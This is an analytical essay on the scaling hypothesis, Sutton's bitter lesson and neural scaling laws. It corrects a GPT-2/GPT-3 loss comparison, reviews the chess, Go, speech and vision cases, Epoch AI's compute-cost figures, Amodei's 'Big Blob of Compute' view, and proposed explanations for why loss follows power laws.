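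In a second interview, which Patel published in November 2025 as *Ilya Sutskever*, he described pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". He now stressed how much worse models generalise than people do. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, he said, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes models make. If he is right, a model can predict text extremely well and still lack part of what people mean by understanding.

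### Why Branwen doubted the argument

Branwen called the pretraining thesis "logically impeccable" but said it had never convinced him. It reminded him of a magic trick in which some information theory and a human benchmark go in and intelligence comes out. Computer science already had methods that would solve every problem in theory, such as AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. Predicting text might have turned out to be another method that worked only in theory.

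*The Scaling Hypothesis* lists several ways the hypothesis could have failed. Learning to reason might have taken more text than exists. The models might have needed to be 100 orders of magnitude larger, or their design might have been incapable of abstraction at any size. A model might also have kept learning facts forever without reaching the harder material. Any of these failures would have been compatible with the claim that a perfect predictor must understand what it predicts.

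What changed his mind was that GPT-3 worked. The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, breaks the enthusiasts' case into four steps, which makes it easier to see how much depended on this one model:

1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss could fall all the way to the unpredictable part of text.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in the text would have a large fraction of all human abilities.
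4. Each affordable increase in scale makes models noticeably more capable.

nost accepted the first three and rejected the fourth. Suppose that the abilities people care about sit in the last sliver of loss, so thin that researchers couldn't tell it from sampling noise. The first three steps could then all be true, and nobody would live to see the result. According to nost, the enthusiasts believed the fourth step because GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, so their evidence was a single comparison.

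That was a fair criticism in 2021. nost's own forecast, that larger models wouldn't be smart in any way GPT-2 wasn't, now looks wrong, and nost no longer endorsed parts of the post by the time it was published. But later models were also trained with much more reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't clearly show what pretraining at larger scale can do alone.

### Did GPT-3 halve the loss?

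Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had cut GPT-2's loss by 50%, from about 3.3 to about 1.73, and asked what a further 30% cut might bring. nost repeated the 50% figure.

The figure is wrong, because the two losses are in different units. For GPT-2, Branwen read a *perplexity* of about 10 from a chart by Radford and colleagues. Perplexity converts a loss into a number of equally likely choices, so a perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among ten tokens. He took the base-2 logarithm of 10, which gives 3.32 bits. For GPT-3 he used OpenAI's compute formula, which gives the loss in nats. Converting both models to the same units gives this:

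| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in nats per token | 2.30 | 1.73 | 25% |
| Loss in bits per token | 3.32 | 2.50 | 25% |
| Perplexity | 10 | 5.6 | 44% |

Even this comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI tested the two models on different collections of text. The formulas that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to a single collection predict a loss of 2.30 nats for a model of GPT-2's size and 1.76 for one with GPT-3's compute, a fall of 23%. So the real improvement was probably about a quarter.

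If anything, the correction helps the hypothesis. If GPT-3 gained its new abilities from a cut of only 25%, then modest cuts matter more than Branwen thought. The further 30% cut he asked about, which he expected to take about a thousand times more compute, would be a slightly bigger step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, rather than a much smaller one.

But an error of a factor of two in the central number did not affect the forecast, because Branwen had not used that number to calculate any part of it. He asked what abilities the next 30% would bring and answered "I don't know", adding that as far as he knew nobody else did either. In a December 2020 note, he wrote that almost no researcher had been willing to go on record about what models with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters could do. The curve gave him a predicted loss of 1.24, but his expectation that a model with that loss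 would be far more capable came from the pretraining thesis and his surprise at GPT-3.

The essay's comparison with people is on even weaker ground. The main text puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character. A footnote guesses that GPT-3 makes about twice the error of a person, which would put people at 0.86 nats per token. To compare these, one needs the length of a token. The text used by Kaplan and colleagues had about 4.2 bytes per token, and in English a byte is nearly always one character. That gives the following rough values:

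| | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| People, according to the main text | 0.7 |
| GPT-3 | 0.6 |
| People, according to the footnote | 0.3 |

The first estimate implies that GPT-3 had already overtaken people at predicting text, and the second that it needed 2.2 million times more compute to catch up. Branwen himself called the second calculation irresponsible, and the first compares people and GPT-3 on different texts, so neither is much use as a benchmark for human-level prediction. The pretraining thesis needs such a benchmark, because its conclusion is about a model that predicts as well as a person. If the 0.7 figure is even roughly right for web pages, GPT-3 reached the human average at prediction while reasoning far worse than people do. Better memory could have made up for its weaker reasoning.

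### Two meanings of "weak" and "strong"

Branwen calls his own view the *strong scaling hypothesis*. He uses "weak scaling hypothesis" for the view he attributed to DeepMind in 2020, that researchers would have to find the right algorithms by more or less rebuilding a mammal's brain one module at a time. Researchers could then enlarge each module, which would be enough to take a system from a rat's intelligence to a person's. This is an outsider's description, and it was soon out of date, since by 2022 Branwen was listing DeepMind among the laboratories that prioritized scaling.

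Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use the same two labels for different claims:

| | "Weak" | "Strong" |
|---|---|---|
| *The Scaling Hypothesis* | Researchers must find the algorithms for intelligence one at a time and then enlarge them | Enlarging one general design is enough |
| Rushing and Gomez-Lavin | Loss on held-out data falls as a power law as compute grows | New cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls |

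Branwen treats these as rival plans for building general intelligence, so choosing one means rejecting the other. In the philosophers' version, the strong claim builds on the weak one, because abilities are supposed to appear as the loss falls. That weak claim is only a scaling law, so DeepMind's researchers could have accepted it in 2020 without giving up their search for better algorithms.

The two strong versions also differ. If models kept gaining new abilities for years but never became generally intelligent, the philosophers' version would be true and Branwen's false. The philosophers also make unpredictability part of the definition, so a way to predict each new ability from the loss would count against their strong hypothesis, though Branwen would presumably welcome it.

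Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that only the weak hypothesis is falsifiable, because the strong one leaves open which abilities will appear and when. But they consider the weak one "uninteresting", because people care about loss only if it is connected to ability. They add that researchers don't know how to measure these abilities. Scores on different parts of a human intelligence test tend to rise and fall together, which is evidence that the test measures something general. Nobody has shown that the same holds for language models, so an IQ score for a model may mean very little.

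Their criticism is right about the hypothesis as they state it, but a forecaster can avoid the problem by naming a task and a model size. Branwen did this at least once, when he estimated from the benchmark graphs that models would solve WinoGrande, a test of whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, by the time they had 10 trillion parameters. That forecast can be proved wrong, but he based it on a trend in test scores, and whether such trends follow from the loss needs separate evidence.

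Another weakness of Branwen's strong hypothesis is that it predicts general intelligence at a sufficient scale without specifying that scale. Naming a task doesn't fix this. If a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute had disappointed everyone, a supporter could have asked for another factor of a thousand. Supporters of the hypothesis should also answer the question Branwen put to sceptics: "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?"

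Because one phrase covers both claims, evidence for the scaling law can easily be mistaken for evidence for the forecast. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen reported that "the curves have not bent; blessings of scale continue to appear". The curves show loss and the "blessings" are new abilities, but loss could keep falling without any more new abilities appearing.

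## The bitter lesson: the history and the advice drawn from it

Sutton, who helped found modern reinforcement learning, wrote his essay for other AI researchers. It contains a history, an explanation of that history, and advice. Each needs its own evidence, because the advice could be good even if the explanation were wrong.

Sutton sees the same pattern repeated over 70 years of AI research. Built-in knowledge improves a program at first but later holds it back, and a rival program that uses search or learning and much more computation overtakes it.

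Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. During a typical research project, the computation a team can afford hardly changes, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes much cheaper, and programs that can use more of it gain the advantage. He concedes that using knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", but he thinks that in practice they do, because time spent on one can't be spent on the other, researchers get attached to their approach, and hand-built parts make a program harder to scale up.

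Sutton's advice is to build in methods for discovering things and leave out what people have already discovered, such as simple ideas about space, objects, other agents and symmetries. He gives this advice partly because computation is cheap and partly because he believes the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so any concepts researchers write down will be too simple.

People often read more into the essay than this. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading, "scale is all you need", from a "soft" one, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. Only the soft reading matches what Sutton wrote. He recommends methods that keep improving as computation grows and doesn't claim that enlarging any given system is enough, so a team that enlarges a system after it has stopped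 improving isn't following him. He gives no formula relating computation to performance and no date by which a general method should win. He doesn't mention language models, and he later questioned whether they follow his advice.

### The four cases

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then scores the positions it reaches. The number of positions grows very quickly with each turn. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves at every turn, which has 10,000 possible sequences after four turns and a million after six. Some programmers tried to reduce the number by having the program consider only the moves a strong player would consider. Others had the program search far more widely and used faster machines to look deeper. IBM's Deep Blue took the second approach and beat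 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, searching about 200 million positions a second.

Go has far more possible positions than chess, with about 130,000 after one move by each player compared with 400. Programmers therefore tried to avoid search by writing knowledge of the game into their programs. Search became much more effective in 2006 with a new algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores the moves that have turned out well so far. Ten years later DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined this kind of search with neural networks trained to judge positions, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Cheap computation alone had not been enough, because somebody first had to invent a search method that suited Go.

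Sutton's speech recognition example begins with a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, the vocal tract and phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of hidden states and assign probabilities to the sounds each state produces. The statistical methods won and came to dominate the field over the following decades. Deep learning later outperformed them, using more data and less built-in knowledge.

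Early vision programs searched images for edges or simple solid shapes, and later ones used hand-designed descriptions of small patches. Deep networks instead learn which features to look for. The turning point was the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs had five guesses at what each picture showed. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024) reports that a network called AlexNet missed the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, improving on earlier systems by more than ten percentage points.

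ImageNet is probably the cleanest of these comparisons, because every entrant had the same images and scoring. Deep Blue had custom chips and IBM's money as well as a different approach, so its victory alone can't show how much the approach contributed.

### How much knowledge the winners kept

Deep Blue contained a lot of chess knowledge. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who describes himself as an outsider to AI, writes in his notes on Sutton's essay that the machine scored positions using roughly 8,000 features. One of them concerned rooks, which are stronger on a column without pawns in the way. If a pawn blocked the column but could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon leave the column, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value it would have on an open column. Its designers considered this rule critically important in the second game against Kasparov.

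Deep Blue's designers thought that speed might not be enough. Their earlier machine, Deep Thought, played at grandmaster level in tournaments, but in a long match a human grandmaster could learn and exploit its weaknesses. In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Feng-hsiung Hsu lists the principles behind the Deep Blue chip. The team would include every scoring rule from chess books and add rules for every known weakness of computer players. "Chip speed is secondary", he wrote. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, also list the complex evaluation function among the reasons for the victory, along with the search chip and the parallel hardware.

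Sutton is right that massive search beat attempts to choose moves as people do. But Deep Blue is poor evidence that chess knowledge was useless, because it used a lot of that knowledge. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, twenty years after Deep Blue's win, is a much better example for him because it showed that hand-written knowledge had become unnecessary. It started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human player.

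The winning vision systems kept less built-in knowledge, but what they kept was important. They use *convolution*, applying the same small filter at every position in an image, so a cat in one corner produces the same response as a cat in the middle. For an image of 200 by 200 pixels, a layer connecting every pixel to every point of an equally large output would need 1.6 billion parameters, whereas a 3-by-3 filter needs nine. Real networks use many filters but still need far fewer parameters than such a layer.

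Sutton treats convolution as a small exception. But it conflicts with his own advice because it builds in a symmetry of space, and he had named both space and symmetries as things to leave out. Researchers have since measured whether networks without convolution can match those with it, given enough data and computation.

The best-known reply to the essay, *A Better Lesson* by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, also raised convolution as its first objection. Published six days after Sutton's post, it argued that making a network learn this symmetry would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. Brooks also argued that human effort had only moved from writing rules for recognising objects to designing the network and collecting and labelling the pictures. He called it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out. One of his examples was a network for self-driving cars that mistook a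 stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can judge the colour of a surface under different kinds of light. Brooks thought that labelling enough pictures to teach a network this would build in knowledge just as much as programming it directly.

The best answer to Brooks is that some of this work can be reused more widely than the rest. Someone can label a photograph "stop sign" without knowing how they recognised it, and the same labelling procedure works for cats or tumours. A programmer who writes a colour-correction stage has to understand colour vision, and the result is of little use for speech. Convolution is an assumption that applies to all images, while Deep Blue's rule about rooks and pawns applies only to chess. Human effort has moved towards the general methods Sutton recommends, but Brooks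 is right that it hasn't disappeared, and his demand that researchers count the total cost is reasonable.

In September 2025 Brooks returned to the argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* and conceded more. He agreed that speech and image recognition had improved radically, and that leaving as much as possible to learning had been critical. But he argued that engineers had still designed the preparation of the input by hand. A typical speech system cuts the sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits each into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers developed to keep compressed speech intelligible to people. Language models receive text already divided into tokens, but this is the weakest example, since a program chooses the tokens largely by counting which strings of letters are common.

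Brooks used the argument to predict that robots trained only on videos of human hands will not become dexterous, because people have long been able to record sound and images but have no comparable technology for touch. If such robots did become as dexterous as people, his case for carefully engineered inputs would be much weaker.

### Are the cases a fair sample?

Sutton chose the four cases because they were prominent, and they have features that many problems lack. In chess and Go, a program can practise against itself as much as the available computing power allows, and the rules determine who won. People recognise speech and objects without being able to explain how, so programmers never had good rules to build in.

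Nielsen points out that operating systems and pocket calculators run on explicit instructions, without deep learning. He argues that algorithms based on human understanding have brought more progress in factoring large numbers than faster hardware has. He thinks that limiting Sutton's claim to AI would make it true by definition, if "AI" means whatever explicit rules do badly. He also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who knew of problems in particle physics that were nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning until researchers built in the symmetries of the theory. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed and suggested that the lesson applies more where knowledge is "weak or hard to express mathematically".

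Rezende's suggestion fits the four cases well. Physicists can write down a symmetry exactly, which nobody could do for the appearance of a cat. The suggestion also gives a researcher with a new problem some idea of whether to expect the pattern, which Sutton's list of successes doesn't.

Thompson and colleagues measured this in a wider sample, using records of performance and computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Differences in computing power accounted for between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance, with chess at 88% and Go at 49%. In both games, ten times the computing power was associated with about 240 more Elo points, enough to score about 80% against a previously equal opponent.

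These percentages probably exaggerate the role of hardware. Computing power is the statistical model's only input, but algorithms improved over the same years, so the model attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to hardware. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures include the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power. They also cite an experiment suggesting that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer, although programmers may have needed modern machines to develop it. The protein result is based on only five systems.

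Weather forecasting is the most interesting of the added cases because it improved greatly with more computation without abandoning built-in human knowledge, as the successful methods in Sutton's history did. The American weather service increased its computing power nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Its average error in predicting temperature three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, and computing power accounted for 94% of the variation in that error. The computers were solving equations from physics, and this built-in knowledge showed no sign of limiting the gains. Forecasters have since begun to use models that learn from past weather, so this case may still come to support Sutton's argument.

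### Cheaper computation and bigger budgets

Sutton's explanation depends on a falling price per operation. Brooks objected that this decline was ending, citing computer architects who thought the doubling time for single-chip computation was lengthening from one year to twenty.

For AI chips, this hasn't happened. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, compared Nvidia's GB300 processor with the P100 of 2016. After adjusting for inflation, the newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much and has roughly 200 times the specified performance, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Across all the AI chips Epoch tracked, performance per dollar rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The gains on real workloads may be larger or smaller than the specifications imply.

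However, the computation used to train leading models has grown much faster than this. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives yearly growth rates for training compute, training cost and performance per dollar. The last column shows the total growth if each rate held for four years.

| | Growth per year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 times | 625 times |
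| Cost of training | 3.5 times | 150 times |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 5 times |

The product of the two lower rows is slightly higher than the top row, partly because the estimates cover different periods. By these figures, about three quarters of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) comes from higher spending and a quarter from cheaper computation. In a separate breakdown by Epoch AI of the growth since 2018, faster chips (1.41 times a year) also account for roughly a quarter, and the rest comes from more chips (1.69 times) and longer training runs (1.53 times).

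Spending mattered in Sutton's own examples too. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, with chips 100 times better and about 75 times as many processors. This rough estimate suggests that buying more hardware contributed nearly as much as improving it. In both chess and Go, teams paid a great deal to reach milestones early. The cost of chess computers peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, while the cost of Go computers peaked in 2008, when one team used supercomputers, and again with AlphaGo.

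The difference matters because the price of computation can keep falling while an AI developer's budget stays the same, but spending can't grow 3.5-fold a year for very long. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, so if anything its growth has sped up. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the largest cloud companies' capital spending was on course in June 2026 to exceed their cash inflows by the end of the year. An August analysis of Anthropic's plans found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit.

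If budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving at the present rate, a tenfold increase in training compute would take nearly six years instead of about 17 months. The history would still support Sutton's advice, but general methods would take longer to overtake specialised ones, and built-in knowledge would stay useful for longer. Brooks's complaint about cost also has more force when progress depends on higher spending, because a university department then falls behind large companies, even though it benefits as much as they do from cheaper computation.

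### How long is "ultimately"?

Sutton claims that general methods are "ultimately the most effective". Nielsen asks whether this means in five years, twenty or a hundred. He argues that even if the claim is true, it gives no guidance on whether to use human knowledge, computation or a mixture over the next five or ten years. He guesses that a program built like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, though he admits he has no evidence for this. He thinks a hybrid was the right choice at the time.

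The objection is fair, and the essay alone isn't enough to answer it. But Sutton's explanation links the wait to the supply of computation, so a researcher can roughly estimate how much more computation the general method would need to win and how long that will take. With computation per dollar growing 49% a year, a fixed budget buys about 7 times as much after five years and 54 times as much after ten. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be about 3,000 times as large after five years. A gap as large as the one between Deep Blue and AlphaGo would take about 22 years to close with cheaper chips alone, and five or six years at the current rate of growth in training compute.

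The best choice for the next five years depends on an organization's budget and deadline. A laboratory whose budget is growing quickly has good reason to bet on the general method now. A small company with a fixed budget and a product due next year can accept everything Sutton wrote and still build in what it knows about the problem, since he agrees that this helps in the short term. The hard part is estimating how much computation the general method would need, which requires measuring how both methods improve as computation increases.

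### Twenty years of computer vision papers

Yousefi and Collins tried to measure how far computer vision research had adopted the bitter lesson. They took up to 200 papers a year, from 2005 to 2024, from CVPR, a leading conference in the field. Three language models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, read each paper's title and abstract and scored it from 0 to 10 on each of five criteria. The criteria were preferring learning to hand engineering, preferring search to rules of thumb, improving with more computation, being general, and relying on fundamental principles instead of imitating people or brains.

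Scores for learning and for improving with computation rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020, but scores for search did not. Yousefi and Collins also compared each paper's total score with the number of citations it had received. The link was strongest in 2015, when each extra point out of 50 was associated with about 15% more citations and the score accounted for 17% of the variation in citations. In most years the score accounted for far less, and in 2021 there was no detectable link.

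The scores are somewhat doubtful. The three models agreed fairly well on four of the scores but hardly at all on fundamental principles, and no human experts rated the papers for comparison. The instructions also gave deep learning as an example of generality and hand-designed features as its opposite, so generality scores would tend to rise as deep learning spread. The instructions counted gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, as a form of search, so search scores would tend to rise too. They didn't, which suggests that the models were responding more to the wording of the abstracts than to the methods.

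Even with perfect scores, the study would measure how widely researchers had adopted the advice, not whether the advice is right. An abstract describes what researchers tried, and citations show what other researchers found useful or fashionable. Yousefi and Collins go too far when they conclude that following Sutton's principles is important for producing influential research, because deep learning papers would have gained citations during a deep learning boom whether or not the principles were true. A better test would run methods from papers from, say, 2010 with today's computation and see whether the ones with high scores improved more.

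## One thesis or three?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a co-author of the Kaplan paper, thinks the three claims belong together. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that he still held a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute". He said that Sutton's bitter lesson, published a couple of years later, was "basically the same", and that the scaling laws for pretraining were one example of it.

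The hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter little, while a few basic ingredients matter a great deal. Amodei thought he had listed seven. The first five were:

1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data and the range of things it covers, which has to be broad
4. the length of training
5. an objective that "can scale to the moon"

An objective is whatever training rewards. Next-token prediction qualifies because a model can keep improving at it until it reaches the irreducible loss. Amodei also counts the goals used in reinforcement learning. His last two ingredients concern normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside a network stable enough for training to work.

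In an August 2023 interview that Patel published as *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei said he had formed this hypothesis between 2014 and 2017, so he didn't derive it from the curves in the Kaplan paper. At Baidu he added layers to speech recognition networks and trained them for longer, and they kept improving. He later saw the same thing in robotics and in agents that played the video game Dota. These observations covered more kinds of problem than the language curves do, but he told Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that he hadn't measured things precisely at the time.

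### A common cause

The three claims mean different things, but they would still belong together if one fact made them all true. Perhaps simple learners turn compute and broad data into ability for some general reason, which would explain the curves of the scaling laws, the history behind the bitter lesson and the forecast of the scaling hypothesis. The AI researcher Beren (2026) makes the most detailed attempt to identify that reason in *Whence the Fractals in our Stars*.

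Beren starts with the data. Most of the world is layered, much as a book has a theme, characters, paragraphs, sentences and words. Each finer level has many more patterns, but each pattern turns up less often. Word frequencies show how these effects can cancel out. Under Zipf's law, which roughly describes most languages, the words ranked 101st to 1,000th by frequency make up about as much of a text as those ranked 11th to 100th, because there are ten times as many of them and each is about a tenth as common. If other patterns behave like this, a model that has learned one level can gain almost as much from learning the next.

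A small calculation shows how this produces a power law. Suppose that each level has ten times as many patterns as the one before and contributes 84% as much to prediction, and that a model needs ten times the parameters to learn one more level. Every tenfold increase in parameters then reduces the remaining loss to 84% of its previous value, which gives an exponent of 0.076, the figure Kaplan and colleagues measured. The 84% is derived from their result, so the calculation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it.

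Beren argues that general learners are useful only when this ratio is close to 100%. If it is much lower, a few patterns explain nearly everything. For example, the only thing to learn from a long, complicated-looking record of biased coin tosses is the bias. If the ratio is above 100%, most of what could be predicted lies in details too fine for any learner to pick up, and the data look like noise.

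On this account, loss falls smoothly because there is something to learn at every level. Built-in knowledge helps at first because it gives a small model some patterns it would otherwise have to learn. It later becomes a handicap because hand-written assumptions never fit real data perfectly, as Beren (2026) argues in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*. Reasoning and planning are rarer patterns in the same data, so a large enough learner should learn them too.

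The main evidence for such a cause is how widely scaling laws appear. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) notes that error falls as a power law across many architectures, tasks and datasets, and suggests that general properties of natural learning tasks explain this. *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (Beren, 2025) argues that the laws are mainly a property of the data, provided the network is general enough.

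Amodei, who is confident that the claims belong together but much less sure why, has offered a similar explanation. He compared language to the electrical noise in a resistor, which mixes fluctuations of many sizes, and suggested that larger networks capture more of a long tail of ever rarer patterns. He called part of this "pure speculation", and had said earlier, in 2023, that "we still don't know" why scaling works. He has also called "scaling laws" a misnomer for what are only "empirical regularities" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

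### More than "add compute"

Amodei's history of the GPT models shows why compute is only one of seven ingredients. He recalled that OpenAI had trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of literary text, mostly fan fiction, and that getting better at predicting it didn't help much with other tasks. Models began to generalise only with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By this account, a lower loss brought wider ability only when the training data was broad.

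Size alone is a poor guide to performance for the same reason. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports the researcher Sara Hooker's case that bigger is not always better. One of her examples is Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. This is a good argument against judging models by size, but Amodei can attribute the difference to better data and longer training, both of which are on his list.

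That flexibility is also a weakness, because with seven ingredients a supporter can nearly always find one to blame for a disappointing result. Amodei told Fridman that critics had predicted an obstacle at every stage, and that each time researchers would "find a way around or scaling just is the way around". If a larger model overcomes the obstacle, that is evidence for the hypothesis, but if researchers have to invent a method to get past it, the critics who said a new method was needed were at least partly right. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, one of his suggested answers to a shortage of text, could support either side. It is a general method that uses a lot of compute, but somebody had to develop it, as with Monte Carlo tree search for Go.

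Beren gives more credit to cleverness than Amodei does. His five conditions for successful scaling overlap with Amodei's list: a suitable objective, data with plenty to learn from, a network that can express what there is to learn, a stable training procedure, and the infrastructure to run it. Most attempts fail to meet at least one condition, which he thinks is why the field took so long to discover scaling. He takes the bitter lesson to mean that the most valuable methods are those that remove such bottlenecks, because they let researchers use ever cheaper computation. His account seems closer to what happened than Amodei's remark that the need for new methods "doesn't matter very much".

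Amodei also uses the term "scaling law" loosely. He told Patel that reinforcement learning shows "the same scaling" as pretraining, because scores in mathematics contests rise by a steady amount each time training increases by a given factor. More compute helps in both cases, but contest scores don't follow the power law that describes pretraining loss. Beren says clear scaling laws exist only for the loss on a fixed kind of pretraining data, and people apply the idea "much more broadly than is technically warranted".

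Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, defines scaling laws as the observation that AI gets "predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". He links the phrase to the Kaplan paper, which measured loss. Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* likewise describes the laws as governing how capabilities improve. Defining the laws this way assumes that lower loss brings ability, which would otherwise have to be argued. Amodei was more careful in 2023, when he told Patel that loss was "super predictable" but that specific abilities were "very hard to predict".

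### From even odds to 90%

Even Amodei did not treat the scaling curves as proof of his forecast. He told Patel that when he first saw the scaling in 2019, he gave it about a 50% chance of leading where he thought it might. By February 2026 he was 90% confident that within ten years there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center", by which he means millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

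He assigned about half of the remaining 10% to disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories. The other half was for the chance that models would fail at tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He was almost certain that models would manage these too, because skills learned on checkable tasks were already carrying over.

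If the law and the forecast were one claim, someone who knew the curves as well as Amodei did should not have been at even odds. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2019 estimate had no deadline and some of his doubt may have been about whether the curves would continue. Still, moving from even odds to nine to one takes evidence nine times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false. The progress he described to Patel was mostly in ability, which loss curves don't measure. Models had gone from the level of a smart high school student to that of a college student, and then to professional work.

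### Worlds in which the claims separate

Loss could stay on its curve through the next thousandfold increase in compute while most of the improvement comes from better prediction of names, quotations and the habits of particular forum users. Models would then become very good at predicting web pages without becoming generally intelligent. Amodei described something similar in 2023, when Patel asked how he would explain a plateau. He said the tokens that matter most for expert programming might be so rare that training would concentrate on everything else, though he thought this unlikely. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among those who accept the curves but doubt the forecast of general intelligence.

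The forecast could also come true even if a scaling law failed. If developers ran out of useful text, the loss might level off well above the fitted curve. They could then put their compute into reinforcement learning, and scaling that up might produce general intelligence. Amodei named reinforcement learning as his fallback in 2023, so he evidently didn't think the forecast depended on one curve. Something similar has already happened on a small scale, when developers built better models after dropping the Kaplan paper's advice on model size.

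Sutton doubts that language models are a clear case of his lesson because they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", as quoted by Rogers. His lesson could hold even if enlarging language models never produced general intelligence. They might improve until they had absorbed most of what people have written, and then a system that learned from its own experience might outperform them. Language models would then be an example of the approach his lesson warns against, like the chess programs that tried to choose moves as people do.

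Networks with built-in knowledge might keep outperforming more general ones even if scaling laws were reliable. Suppose that a network with some physics built in has a scaling exponent of 0.2 and a more general network has one of 0.1. A hundredfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss of the physics network by 60% and that of the general network by 37%, so any lead the physics network has grows with scale. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) reports a pattern like this for networks that predict the forces between atoms.

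### What would support a common cause

Amodei could reply that he never said one claim logically implies another, only that they are true for the same reason. That is reasonable, but his argument then has to assume that shared reason. Yellow fingers and lung cancer often occur together because smoking causes both. A patient's yellow fingers are some evidence of lung cancer, but only on the assumption that smoking stained them, rather than dye the patient handles at work.

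Power-law curves can have another cause. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small language-model networks on random walks. They joined about 8,000 points at random with about 50,000 links and generated sequences by moving from point to point along the links. The network had to predict the next point. These data have no power laws and no layers of increasingly rare patterns, and the network can learn only which points are linked. The loss above the floor still fell as a power law in parameters and data, and the formula fitted nearly as well as it does for language.

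How much this matters depends on how likely the curves would be without Beren's mechanism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the mechanism a 50% chance and thinks it would produce power laws 95% of the time. If power laws would otherwise appear only 10% of the time, seeing them should raise that person's confidence to about 90%. If they would otherwise appear 80% of the time, it should rise only to about 54%. The random-walk result makes the second case more plausible than it was.

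The exponents may be better evidence than the existence of a power law. For random walks, counting how often each move occurs would make the reducible loss fall in proportion to 1/D, an exponent of 1. The networks' exponent for data was about 0.75, compared with roughly 0.5 for language in the same study. When Barkeshli and colleagues replaced real text with simpler and simpler imitations, the exponent for parameters changed steadily, but the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. So the complexity of the data seems to affect at least one of the exponents.

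A theory that predicted an exponent from the text would be stronger support. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, did this for the relation between loss and the amount of data. They used two measurements:

- The link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, in proportion to n^(−β).
- The avoidable uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the model uses n earlier tokens, in proportion to n^(−γ).

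With P tokens of training text, random noise in the measured links is proportional to P^(−1/2). A model can learn from a link only if it stands out from this noise, so the distance over which it can use context grows as P^(1/(2β)). Putting that distance into the second relation gives the predicted exponent for data:

α = γ / (2β)

For a collection of simple children's stories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. With ten times as much text, a model should be able to use context about 3.7 times as long, and its reducible loss should fall by about 35%. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the curves the group measured, with no constants adjusted to fit.

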